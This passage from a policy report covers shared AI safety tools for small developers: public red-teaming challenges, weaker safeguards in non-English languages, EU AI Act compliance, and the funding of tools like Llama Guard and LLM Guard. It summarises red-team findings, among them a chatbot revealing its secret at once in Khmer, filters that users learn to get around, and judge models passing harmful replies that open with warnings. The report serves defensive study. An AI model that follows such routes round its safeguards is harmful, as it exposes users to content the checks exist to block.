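Testers in Singapore's 2026 challenge had similar trouble reusing attacks. Vietnamese testers quickly found a weakness in their own language, but the same approach didn't produce comparable results on applications in other languages, such as Malay. Some of those applications may have run on a different model, so language may not be the only reason. Even on the same application, an identical prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, so a developer who tries an old attack only once and sees it fail learns very little about whether the application is vulnerable to it.

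The broader pattern of weaker safeguards outside English has lasted longer. It appeared in Singapore's 2024 challenge, in the institutes' joint test and again in 2026, across different models and harms. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes an application that took 1.09 hours to break in English but revealed its secret immediately in Khmer. But in 2026, one of the four types of attack worked less often in regional languages (26%) than in English (38%), and in Singapore's 2024 challenge, safeguards in Mandarin were about as strong as in English, though they were weaker in the joint test.

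Findings about cultural bias probably stay useful longer than individual prompts, because prejudice about caste or region comes from society, and many models learn from what people write. The findings still need local checks. For example, one of the joint test's copyright prompts was invalid in Canada, where the rights to T. S. Eliot's poems had already expired.

There is less evidence about fine-tuned versions. The 2026 challenge used both Google's Gemma 3 and SEA-LION, which AI Singapore built on Gemma for Southeast Asian languages, but IMDA averaged its regional results across countries, so they don't separate the two models. Fine-tuning could also bring back failures that the upstream developer had fixed, since even harmless training data can weaken refusals.

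A direct study would rerun the prompts that caused failures in 2024 on later models and on several fine-tuned versions of each. Local testers would also write new prompts for the same harm categories. If the old prompts rarely worked but the new ones often did, later models would still be failing in the same categories, and small developers would benefit more from reusing the list of categories than the old prompts.

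### When volunteers test the safety tools

Volunteers can also test the shared tools themselves. At the second DEF CON challenge, in 2024, participants looked for flaws in an open model, OLMo, and in the guard classifier WildGuard. According to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, a flaw counted only if it wasn't already in the model card, so users could learn something new from each accepted report about a tool they might be relying on.

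At the Open Safeguard Hackathon in San Francisco on 8 December 2025, 75 participants worked on open safety models, especially gpt-oss-safeguard. *Open Collaboration in Action*, by Chang, Jernite and Shen, describes tracks for writing policies, testing models and building real applications. One team removed the policy to find out what the classifier allowed by default. Another tested non-English policies and prompts for humanitarian work.

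Both projects looked for weaknesses that could affect the homework company's own filter. Chang and colleagues link to the projects but give no error rates, so the event is more useful for finding tests to repeat than as evidence that the classifier works. OpenAI, which made the classifier, helped organise the event and offered selected participants up to $50,000 in credits.

### The case for and against relying on volunteers

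The main argument for these exercises is that a large and varied group finds harms that specialists miss. If each tester has a 10% chance of noticing a particular failure, a team of three has about a 27% chance of finding it (1 − 0.9³), and a group of 20 has about an 88% chance. This assumes that testers search independently, so three colleagues who think alike would do worse. Adding testers who don't know Thai also wouldn't help find an insult that exists only in Thai.

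In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) argue that public exercises can help small companies meet duties they otherwise couldn't. Several of them worked for Humane Intelligence or IMDA, so they were partly assessing their own events. Direct help also reaches few companies. Five organisations submitted applications to ARIA, and four took part in a follow-up event at a security conference in October 2024. Other companies have to rely on what the organisers publish.

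Red-teaming results can take a long time to be published. NIST published its report on ARIA in November 2025, about a year after the red-teaming, by which time many developers had moved on to newer models. Organisers may also hold back successful attacks, since publishing them would help attackers as well as defenders. But when only the sponsors receive the data, as in Gray Swan's contest, small developers can't test whether their own versions have the same weaknesses.

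Many participants are unpaid. Gray Swan paid $171,800 in prizes to 161 people out of thousands, and Singapore's 2026 challenge offered only token prizes. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) gives another reason to take part, treating public events as a way for communities to learn how AI fails and to raise their own concerns. A contest that collects attacks for AI companies and publishes little serves that purpose poorly.

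Most of the organisers have continued their work. IMDA ran its second challenge with a new partner, Terra Systems, and Gray Swan announced another contest, on deceptive reasoning in AI models, for May 2025. Humane Intelligence was still active in October 2025. The institutes' network has a new name, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes its members' move to testing agents.

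### What the homework company can borrow

Some published tests cover uses close to the company's product. *Responsible AI Benchmark*, from Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, tests models in four roles, including a physics tutor, using harmful prompts with local references. *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025) introduces a dataset that covers Singlish, Malay and Tamil as well as English and Chinese. The joint test's prompts are public in Moonshot. A company working in Hausa could start with the attacks from the African contest.

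| Question about the chatbot | What the company can borrow | What it has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Does it judge pupils by who they are? | IMDA's comparisons of students with the same marks but a different age or gender | Names, schools and districts that its pupils would recognise |
| Does it agree with wrong answers? | DEF CON's finding that chatbots often go along with the user | Mistakes that pupils make in each subject and year |
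| Is it safe in the second language? | Prompts from the joint test or the African contest | Slang, spelling mistakes and messages that mix languages |
| Does it do the whole assignment? | Gray Swan's category for agents that give forbidden help, such as "doing all the homework" | The company's own rule and real assignments |

Developers may need to rewrite the tests they borrow. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) took 148 of the 158 fraud and data-leak tasks in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* from existing datasets, but they still had to turn many questions into instructions and write simulated tools for the agents to use. The homework company would have to do the same if its chatbot began emailing teachers.

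Someone fluent in the second language would also have to read the replies. In the joint test, the judge model's ratings differed from human ratings on 18.9% of the Japanese replies and 15% of the Telugu ones. In the most common kind of mismatch, the judge model passed a reply that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help.

The company could run a small exercise of its own for the tests it has to add. It might ask eight teachers and twelve older pupils to spend two hours testing the chatbot, with the consent of the school and the parents. The pupils would try ordinary homework and report answers that were wrong, unfair or too helpful. Adults would test self-harm, abuse and other subjects that could distress a child. Afterwards, the company could ask the testers some of the questions from NIST's questionnaires, such as whether they trusted the application.

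Two teachers would then label each reported reply separately and discuss any disagreements. The company could store every confirmed failure with a description of a good answer and run the set several times on each new version of the chatbot. It should also keep some prompts that the chatbot handled well, because the next round of fine-tuning may make it fail on those.

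## Whether using shared tools satisfies the law

No free safety tool gives a small developer legal proof that its product complies with the EU's AI Act. Test logs and scores can serve as evidence, but their value depends on which duties the company has. The developer of an ordinary homework chatbot has few duties under the Act, although a feature that assesses pupils could add many more.

### When fine-tuning makes a team a model provider

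The AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose AI models and another for AI systems, the products that people build from these models. A model's provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies another organisation's model takes on these duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

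A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter for each token. Suppose the homework company trains its 8-billion-parameter model on 40,000 examples of 500 tokens each and goes through them three times. That makes 60 million tokens, so the fine-tuning takes:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (6 × 10⁷) ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁸ operations

The company may not know how much compute went into the base model, but it can work out a minimum. The Commission's usual sign of a general-purpose model is training that took more than 10²³ operations. A third of that is about 3.3 × 10²², more than 11,000 times what the company used. To use that much compute, it would have to train on nearly 700 billion tokens instead of 60 million.

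A team that did cross it would only have to document its own changes and new training data. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The Act may also disadvantage small teams that choose open models because they are cheap. It normally requires model providers to give documentation to the companies that build on their models, but it can exempt providers of free and open-source models. These teams may therefore have no legal right to the information that a paying customer of a closed model would receive.

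### What the finished chatbot owes

The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines a system's provider as whoever develops it and puts it on the market under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. The homework company is therefore a provider, even if it is based outside the EU. A school that uses the chatbot is a deployer. Releasing the chatbot under an open-source licence wouldn't remove its transparency duties.

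Article 50 contains two such duties. The company must make sure pupils know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and it must mark generated text in a form that software can detect. Telling pupils takes one line on the screen. Marking is harder because the mark can be lost when a pupil copies, shortens or retypes an answer. None of the four kinds of shared tool marks text.

Article 50 does not require a hazard benchmark or a guard classifier. The Act requires far more of high-risk systems, and Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, includes several in education. Under the annex's wording, small differences between features can affect whether a system counts as high-risk.

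| Feature | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Explains a maths problem when a pupil asks | Not on the list |
| Marks essays for a school | On the list, because it evaluates learning outcomes |
| Works out what a pupil has learned and chooses the next exercise | Probably on the list, which includes outcomes used to steer learning |
| Watches for cheating during a test | On the list |
| Counts spelling mistakes for a teacher who decides the mark | May qualify for an exemption for narrow tasks |

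A team could easily add the feature in the third row without thinking of it as grading. To use the exemption in the last row, the company has to write down why the system poses no significant risk and register it in an EU database. It can't use the exemption if the system profiles individual pupils.

A high-risk provider needs a risk management process, controls on its data, technical documentation, automatic records, instructions for schools and a way for people to oversee the system. It must also show that the system is accurate, robust and secure, and have written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring it (a quality management system). Evaluation frameworks and benchmarks can help with the testing but with little else.

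The company would usually assess its own compliance. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that, among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessment bodies. Self-assessment saves the company a fee, but its three people must judge for themselves whether their file meets the requirements.

ACT, a trade association for small technology companies, cites Commission estimates that compliance for one high-risk product costs hundreds of thousands of euros. The estimated 74 hours of testing for the homework company's first release would cost €3,700 at €50 an hour. Even if the Commission's figure is several times too high for a simple product, free testing software would remove only a small part of the compliance cost.

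### What the AI Omnibus changed

The Omnibus amended the AI Act on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply. The law firm Cooley lists the main changes to the timetable.

| Rule | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots must disclose that they are AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marking, for products already on the market by 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
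| High-risk uses in Annex III, including education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Every member state must have a regulatory sandbox | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

A grading feature that reaches the market before December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. A team that retrains its model every few months would have to decide whether each retraining counts as a significant change. If the company intends the feature for public authorities, which may include state schools, it must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

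The Omnibus also reduces paperwork. The Commission must create a simplified documentation form for smaller companies, and outside assessors must accept it. Small and medium-sized companies may meet parts of the quality management duty in a simplified way unless they have partner or linked enterprises, so a start-up partly owned by a larger firm might not qualify. Neither concession lowers the level of protection the product must provide.

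Much of the new relief is for larger companies. The Omnibus extends several concessions to small mid-caps, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as firms that have outgrown the small-business category but employ fewer than 750 people. They must also have either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. A team of three already counted as a small business, so it doesn't benefit from this extension.

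Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test products under an authority's supervision, could be more useful. ACT welcomes the plan for an EU-level sandbox that gives small firms priority, but warns that the entry requirements aren't settled. The Omnibus opens that sandbox only to systems whose provider also developed the underlying model and to systems in very large platforms and search engines. The homework company builds on someone else's model, so it would have to apply to a national sandbox.

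ACT had also asked for practical templates and support tools, and complains that small companies mostly got changes to the legal text. The fines may be less frightening for a firm of three than they sound. A small company that breaks the transparency rules can be fined at most €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is lower. If the firm had a turnover of €400,000, its maximum fine would be €12,000, and losing its school contracts could easily cost more.

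### Two American examples

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, has no exemption for small companies. It covers companion chatbots, meaning those that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It probably doesn't cover a plain homework helper, but it might cover one that remembers pupils, chats about their day and acts as a friend.

Operators of companion chatbots must have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, refer users at risk to a crisis service and publish details of the procedure. If they know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue. A guard classifier could detect many messages about suicide and self-harm, but the company would still have to write the procedure, choose the crisis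 service and check that the referral works.

By contrast, a Texas law that took effect on the same day forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system with the intention of encouraging self-harm or crime, so a careless but well-meaning team is unlikely to break it. Developers who discover a violation through their own testing, including red-teaming, have a defence. So do those who find one in an internal review and substantially follow NIST's risk framework or a similar one.

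### Evidence and proof

Under EU product law, a company that follows a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal gains a presumption of conformity. Authorities must then assume that the company meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. The Commission asks the European standards bodies, mainly CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards. It checks each one against the law and, if satisfied, lists it.

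This route is barely available under the AI Act. The standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline and then an extended one. As of October 2026, they had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service keeps up to date. That standard, EN 18286, took legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

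The other standards are still in development. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) was open for comment as a draft in May, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists a January 2027 publication date for the cybersecurity standard. Small companies may also find the process hard to follow. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness in how the standards are written.

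EN 18286 matters to the homework company only if its product becomes high-risk. EVS, Estonia's standards body, links the standard to Article 17 of the Act, which covers quality management. Following the standard would show that the company has sound procedures, but not that the chatbot gives safe answers about self-harm.

| What the company can show | Legal effect for a high-risk product |
|---|---|
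| It follows EN 18286 | Presumption of conformity with the quality management requirements that the standard covers |
| It has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Evidence of how it manages AI, with no presumption |
| It has a good AILuminate grade | Evidence from one test, with no presumption |
| It has logs from a guard classifier | Evidence that a safeguard was running, with no presumption |

Official approval of a document doesn't necessarily create a presumption of conformity either. Makers of general-purpose models can use an EU code of practice to demonstrate compliance, but the preamble to the Omnibus says that such codes have limited legal effect and don't create that presumption.

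Even if the Commission wanted to recognise a benchmark, it would be a poor substitute for a standard. The Act sets no maximum rate of harmful replies, so there is no legal pass mark to compare a score with. Most high-risk duties also concern what the company does over time, and a test of 12,000 prompts can't show that someone reads complaints or that a teacher can overrule a mark.

The new law comes closest to naming shared tools in a ban that has been in force since 2 December 2026. The ban covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider can break it unintentionally if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the safeguards are inadequate. The preamble lists refusal training, guardrails, content classifiers and filters among the possible safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match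 the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the risk. A team that adds an image generator to its chatbot would therefore need both a filter and test results showing that it works.

Courts may weigh the same records differently. EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring in new product liability rules that treat software as a product. Under these rules, people harmed by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that its maker was careless. A good testing record wouldn't rule out such a claim, though it might help the company argue that the chatbot wasn't defective. The record would matter more in a negligence case, which depends on whether the company took reasonable care.

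The company also bears the risk of choosing a poor tool. Under the Act, suppliers to a provider of a high-risk AI system must normally agree in writing what information and help they will give. The Omnibus keeps an exemption for those who release tools, other than general-purpose models, under a free and open-source licence. If a regulator asked how a free testing tool worked, the company might have only its public documentation to rely on.

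### Turning benchmark scores into legal requirements

COMPL-AI is free software meant to connect the EU AI Act's requirements to benchmark results. ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI released it in 2024. It breaks a broad principle in the Act, such as robustness and safety, into measurable technical requirements. It then runs benchmarks for each requirement and combines the results into a score. For example, it links its score for resistance to cyberattacks to Articles 15 and 55.

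A mapping between public benchmarks and legal requirements saves a developer from working out which of several hundred benchmarks relate to which part of the law. It also shows which requirements lack a good benchmark. Someone who disagrees with the mapping can inspect it.

The scores are harder to interpret. Suppose a model scores 0.9 on one security benchmark and 0.5 on another, and the tool reports the average, 0.7. The Act doesn't specify whether 0.7 is enough, and the average doesn't show the weaker result. If the lower-scoring benchmark tests for hidden instructions, it might be the only one that matters to a developer whose chatbot reads web pages.

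Also, COMPL-AI tests a model, but many duties apply to the finished product and the company behind it. It doesn't determine whether a product is high-risk or whether the company using the tool is a provider or a deployer. The homework company would have to settle both questions before it knew which scores mattered.

### Twelve compliance checkers

Other free tools are meant to answer those legal questions. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) is the first systematic study of them. It covers 12 tools, selected from 45 candidates because they were public, reasonably popular and based on the final text of the Act. Eight were questionnaires, two were chatbots, and two, including COMPL-AI, analysed technical material. The most visited had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

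The researchers wrote descriptions of six AI systems, each meant to fall under a different part of the Act:

- software that reads employees' emotions at work (prohibited)
- a program that screens job applicants' CVs (high-risk)
- a customer-service chatbot for an online shop (transparency duties)
- a general-purpose model that other companies can use (model provider duties)
- an email spam filter (minimal risk)
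- a model used only for research (outside the Act)

They entered all six into the eight questionnaires, which produced 48 reports. The shortest reports averaged 46 words and the longest 1,023. All eight questionnaires gave a risk level and listed some duties, but only four established whether the user was a provider or a deployer. A small developer needs to know which it is, because providers and deployers have different duties.

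The researchers also checked which of 18 articles each of the 12 tools covered.

| Part of the Act | Tools that covered it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | 10 |
| Whether a system is high-risk | 10 |
| Transparency duties | 9 |
| Risk management, data, documentation, oversight and security | 4 or 5 for each article |
| Assessing the effects on fundamental rights | 3 |
| Registration | 3 |

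None of the six questionnaires that adapt to the user's answers covered the articles in the fourth row. A homework company that added grading could therefore learn from them that its product was high-risk, but not what to do about it.

The advice was often vague. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained a hedging word such as "may" or "likely". Some hedging is right, since a questionnaire can't cover every fact about a product, but the reports often left out which missing fact would settle the matter. Of 220 sentences containing words such as "must" or "should", 168 weren't instructions the user could carry out, and most of those only stated a duty.

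Some of the tools' answers were wrong or unstable. One questionnaire treated all real-time biometric identification as prohibited, although the ban is narrower. One chatbot wrongly classified a system as prohibited when using GPT-4o, but correctly classified the same system as high-risk when using GPT-5. In another conversation, a chatbot changed its answer after the user objected. None of the 12 tools visibly checked whether the user's answers were complete or consistent.

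Tao and colleagues conclude that relying on these tools may create a "false sense of compliance" and that developers should use them only for a first look. They have strong evidence that the tools leave gaps and give vague advice, but weaker evidence that people are misled, because they didn't follow real users to see what they did with a report. They also didn't establish the legally correct answer in every case, and they selected the tools in September 2025, before the Omnibus changed the law. Some of the questionnaires stop at classifying risk, but that is hardly a fault because they don't claim to do more.

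The homework company could still benefit from checkers by running two of them on the same written description of its product. If they disagreed, the company would know which question to take to a lawyer. An hour of the lawyer's time is likely to be more useful spent on that question than on explaining the whole Act.

### A safe harbour for teams that use approved tools

A safe harbour would give small developers a clearer answer. A regulator would publish a list of approved tools, with instructions and pass marks. A team that used them, kept the records and fixed the failures it found would be safe from fines, or the regulator would have to presume that it had taken reasonable care.

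Experts would judge the tools once, so thousands of small teams would not have to guess what an authority will accept. Teams would also have a reason to test, as they do under the Texas defence, which protects developers who look for violations and find them.

EU law already contains narrower versions. The Omnibus confirms that high-risk products that meet the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, are "deemed to comply" with the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. Companies that follow an agreed sandbox plan and the authority's guidance in good faith also cannot be fined under the AI Act.

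The most serious objection to a list of approved tools is that it would stop practice from improving. The first of the AI standards requested by the Commission took legal effect 41 months after the request. Over roughly the same period, guard classifiers went from Meta's first fixed list of harms to models that apply any policy a developer writes. A list updated that slowly would have recommended outdated tools.

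Suppose an approved filter catches 80 of every 100 harmful replies when it is added to the list, but only 50 two years later, because users have learned to get around it. A newer filter that isn't on the list catches 90. A team that switches would cut the number of harmful replies getting through from 50 to 10, but lose its legal protection. It could run both filters, but it would have to pay to run the old one just to keep that protection.

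A safe harbour could also reward box-ticking. Once a team had passed, further testing could only cost it money or reveal a problem it would have to fix. Tao and colleagues warn that users of compliance checkers can leave out facts or reword their answers until they get a better result, and a valuable legal benefit would make that more tempting.

Under US children's privacy rules, companies that follow an industry programme approved by the Federal Trade Commission count as complying. In 2021, the Commission removed one programme, Aristotle, from its approved list after raising concerns that it wasn't monitoring its members closely enough. Approved tools and programmes therefore need continuing supervision, as do the companies that rely on them.

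It would be better for the regulator to set a performance standard than to approve particular products. Any filter could qualify if it caught enough harmful text and raised few enough false alarms on a hidden test that the regulator renewed each year. This would let developers switch to better tools, though the regulator would need tests in many languages and for many kinds of product.

The team would still have to test its own rules on its own kind of user, so the safe harbour would save much less work than intended. The benefit to a small developer would be knowing when it had done enough to satisfy the law.

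The protection should probably cover fines but not compensation. If a chatbot passed every approved test and then gave a pupil advice that led to an injury, the regulator could reasonably decide not to punish the company. But if the rule also blocked the family's claim for compensation, they would bear the cost of an injury the tests failed to prevent.

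## Who should pay for shared tools, and who keeps them working

Companies, foundations and governments have provided millions of dollars to launch shared safety tools, but money to keep the tools working has been harder to secure. Since 2025, several popular tools have changed owners, stopped receiving updates or announced a closing date. No single kind of funder provides enough money, steady support, independence from the companies being tested and a say for small developers all at once, so most realistic funding plans combine several kinds.

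### Why nobody pays for everyone

In the earlier cost example, 1,000 developers need the same tool, and each would spend $200,000 to build its own. A shared version costs $2.2 million to build and maintain, and each developer spends another $10,000 to install it. The table leaves out residual work, which is the same in every row.

| Who pays for the tool | Cost to one paying developer |
|---|---|
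| Each developer builds its own | $200,000 |
| One developer pays for everyone | $2,210,000 |
| 12 developers share the cost | about $193,000 |
| 100 developers share the cost | $32,000 |
| All 1,000 share the cost | $12,200 |
| Other people pay (installation only) | $10,000 |

The last row shows why developers are tempted to free-ride, using the shared tool without contributing to it. A developer that paid for the whole tool would spend $2.2 million to save itself $190,000, so none will do it alone. Yet the 1,000 developers together would save $190 million, about 86 times what the tool costs.

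The last two rows differ by only $2,200, and most developers would pay that to be sure of having the tool. But one developer's $2,200 hardly affects whether the tool exists, so each can keep its money and hope that others pay. A pledge that takes effect only when 100 developers have signed would remove the fear of paying for nothing, but each developer would still prefer to let 100 others sign and then use the tool for free.

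Real developers also differ in how much they save. A platform with hundreds of millions of users might save more than $2.2 million, and would then pay for the tool even if no one else contributed. Many small teams would never have built the tool and have little money to contribute. Large users and outside funders will probably have to provide nearly all the money, which leaves small developers with little influence unless the funders give them some.

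### Most of the bill comes after the launch

In the example, upkeep accounts for $2 million of the $2.2 million. A company that has already built a tool for itself can publish the code at little extra cost, as Discord did with Osprey, but answering outside users' bug reports for years is a much bigger commitment.

Safety tools also go out of date quickly. Test prompts leak into training data, new base models produce replies that an older judge model may score incorrectly, and users learn to get around a classifier. Suppose a benchmark has 12,000 hidden prompts, replaces a quarter of them each year in each of three languages, and spends $20 to write and check each new prompt. The new prompts would cost $180,000 a year, before any spending on staff, computing or a better judge model.

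When one company pays for a shared tool, it can also shut that tool down, as Google is doing with its Perspective API, a free online service that scores how toxic a comment is. Google released it in 2017, and by 2021 it was handling about 500 million requests a day, according to OODA Loop. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs the service, says that it will close after 31 December 2026 and that users will get no direct help with moving to another tool. Jigsaw attributes the closure to lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind and a change in its own mission.

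Perspective runs on Google's servers, so its users can't keep it running themselves. A downloaded classifier keeps running, but without updates it will gradually get worse at recognising new kinds of harm.

### Seven tools and their sponsors

The record of the best-known tools is mixed.

| Tool | What it does | Who has paid for it | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Runs tests on models | UK government | Frequent new versions |
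| Coop | Helps people review flagged content | ROOST's donors | Version 1.0 in June |
| AILuminate | Measures harmful replies | MLCommons' members and sponsors | Active, with tests in English, French and Chinese |
| Llama Guard | Classifies prompts and replies | Meta | Available, but Meta listed no successor to the 2025 version in August |
| Promptfoo | Attacks and tests AI applications | Investors and business customers | OpenAI agreed to buy its maker in March |
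| LLM Guard | Filters prompts and replies | Protect AI, then Palo Alto Networks | Archived in July |
| Perspective | Scores toxic comments | Google | Closes on 31 December |

Meta's plans for open models changed twice in 2026. In April it launched a closed model, Muse Spark. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that the current Llama models would stay available. VentureBeat's *Goodbye, Llama* points out that this left open whether there would be new ones. By August, Meta had released an open model, Muse Glimmer, and promised to open the weights of a more powerful one, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

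Meta has not updated Llama Guard to match its newer models. OpenRouter's *Llama Guard 4 12B* (2025) dates the latest version to 30 April 2025 and describes it as a derivative of Llama 4 Scout. Meta's documentation, including *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, still listed that version alongside the new Muse models in August 2026. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* strongly recommends using the new model with additional guardrails. A small developer that paired it with Llama Guard 4 would have to check whether a classifier from an older model family could judge the new model's replies.

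Meta may not have abandoned Llama Guard. SourcePulse's *PurpleLlama*, a page that tracks the project containing it, showed recent changes to the code in May 2026. But changing the code doesn't retrain the classifier, and a small developer can't make Meta retrain it.

LLM Guard, a free toolkit with more than 35 scanners for problems such as leaked passwords and toxic text, fared worse. According to Cankurt's *Protect AI Guardian*, Palo Alto Networks bought its maker, Protect AI, in July 2025. Ben (2026) reports in *LLM Guard Is Archived* that development slowed and that the project became read-only on 9 July 2026. The existing code still works, but its owners will no longer fix security flaws or retrain its models. Ben works for Grepture, which sells a replacement, and so has a reason to stress the risks of keeping the old tool.

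LLM Guard's open licence let other people continue developing it. PyPI's *llm-guardrails-maintained* describes a fork (a separate continuation of the same code) with bug fixes, a new scanner and support for recent versions of Python. A team of three that relied on LLM Guard now has to decide whether to trust the new maintainers with software that reads all its users' messages.

Promptfoo had far more users when OpenAI bought it. Webster and D'Angelo, in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, report that more than 350,000 developers had used it and 130,000 used it each month. They promise to keep the tool open source and to keep supporting models from many companies. OpenAI (2026) also promises to continue the open-source project while building the technology into Frontier, its platform for business customers. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* reports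 that the price was not disclosed.

The sale could give Promptfoo more money and better access to research. It also means that OpenAI, whose models people test with Promptfoo, will decide which attacks Promptfoo's engineers add next. If OpenAI neglected attacks that worked especially well on its own models, outsiders could publish those attacks or fork the tool, but someone would first have to notice the gap.

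All four tools in the table that companies owned at the start of 2026 have changed owner, gone a long time without a new version or been given a closing date. The three that belong to a government or a nonprofit are still active. But seven prominent tools are too few to establish a rule, and the active ones are young. Inspect appeared in 2024 and ROOST launched in 2025, while Perspective will have lasted nine years when it closes.

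### What the money after Heartbleed bought

Software security has a longer history with shared tools. On 7 April 2014, the public learned of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read passwords and private encryption keys from servers. It exposed an estimated 24% to 55% of popular websites that used encryption. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) reports that OpenSSL had no full-time developers at the time, received about $2,000 a year in donations and had almost 1,500 unresolved issues, although much of the internet depended on it.

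Within weeks, the Linux Foundation set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative to pay for neglected projects of this kind. OpenForum Europe's *More than a year after Heartbleed, has anything changed* reports that 19 companies initially committed almost $4 million. According to eWEEK, commitments later reached about $5.5 million over three years.

For OpenSSL, the initiative paid for two full-time developers and an outside audit of the code, and donations paid for two more developers. The initiative also enabled the team to hold its first meeting in 15 years, according to the Linux Foundation's *Answering the Call for Werner Kochs Everywhere*. At that meeting, the team drafted rules for releases, coding style and security.

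Walden measured what followed.

| | Before Heartbleed | After Heartbleed |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the code per month | about 46 | about 169 |
| People contributing per month | about 7 | about 21 |
| Automated tests of individual parts | 42 | 152 by 2019 |
| Known vulnerabilities reported per year | 4 | 30 in 2014–2016, then 7 |

The rise in reported vulnerabilities was good news because the project was mostly clearing out old faults. Only five of the 91 found from 2014 to 2016 were in code written after Heartbleed. Walden concludes that a low count may mean that nobody is looking. Few reported failures in a guard classifier may mean the same.

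Most of the improvements lasted until at least the end of 2019. Publicity probably helped as well as money, since Heartbleed made OpenSSL famous and attracted hundreds of new contributors, though most of them made only one change. But volunteers had been free to help for 16 years before that, and the project improved only once some people could work on it full-time.

The initiative did less well elsewhere. It funded both the Network Time Protocol project, whose software synchronizes computers' clocks, and a hostile fork of it. Linux Magazine's *The Core Infrastructure Initiative Revisited* reports that this left two rival projects, still short of money and staff, and that the initiative renewed neither grant for 2017. The initiative's first survey had found more than 170 projects that might be at risk. If it had divided $5.5 million equally among them, each would have received about $11,000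 a year. Its head, Nicko van Someren, said it would pay for maintenance but preferred work with long-term value to "preserving the status quo".

The response to Heartbleed is therefore strong evidence that a modest sum can rescue a neglected tool, but it also suggests that donors may wait for a disaster before they give. It offers less guidance on keeping a tool independent of its funders. The steering group that chose the projects consisted of the funders and the Linux Foundation, according to the Linux Foundation's *Announcing Rapid Progress on Core Infrastructure Initiative*. That arrangement was fairly harmless because OpenSSL, unlike a hazard benchmark, doesn't grade the companies that use it.

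### Public money

Taxes deal with free-riding directly, because a government can pay for a tool even if few of its users contribute. The amounts needed are also small by government standards. The UK's science and technology department allotted the AI Security Institute £66 million for 2025/26 and plans £60 million a year from then until 2029/30 (DSIT, 2025). The $2.2 million tool in the example would take about 3% of one year's budget, though that budget covers all the institute's research, of which Inspect is only one part.

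A plan that runs to 2030 gives users more certainty than most companies offer. But DSIT calls its figures a guide and keeps the right to move money away from work that isn't delivering as expected. With inflation at 2%, a flat £60 million would also be worth about £56.5 million by 2029/30.

Governments can also change an institute's priorities. In 2025, the UK renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which supporters saw as a logical step, according to Improve the News' *UK*. The institute then opened a £5 million fund, described in Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, with grants of up to £200,000 for subjects such as misuse and the protection of critical systems. Given that focus, the fund is unlikely to support work such as a test for bullying in Hausa.

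Singapore has placed its tools with the AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit wholly owned by IMDA, the government body behind the Starter Kit. This suits small developers better than the British arrangement because the foundation focuses on companies that test finished applications. The EU has so far relied more on regulatory sandboxes, which commit public staff to advising companies but don't keep any particular classifier or benchmark up to date.

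Public bodies don't sell the models they test, so they have less reason than companies to go easy on them. But they aren't entirely neutral. DSIT expects its research budget to drive economic growth and support the government's plan to expand AI use, and a harsh public test of a British company's model could conflict with those aims.

### Upstream developers and a possible levy

Upstream developers have the staff, data and computing power to make good tools, and they often need the same tools for their own products. One company can provide a large amount of free checking, and later withdraw it. At the $0.18 per million tokens that OpenRouter charges for Llama Guard 4, checking 500 million texts of 300 tokens each would cost $27,000 a day, or nearly $10 million a year. Perspective probably costs Google much less per request because it is an older and simpler kind of service, but the figure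 gives a rough idea of the scale.

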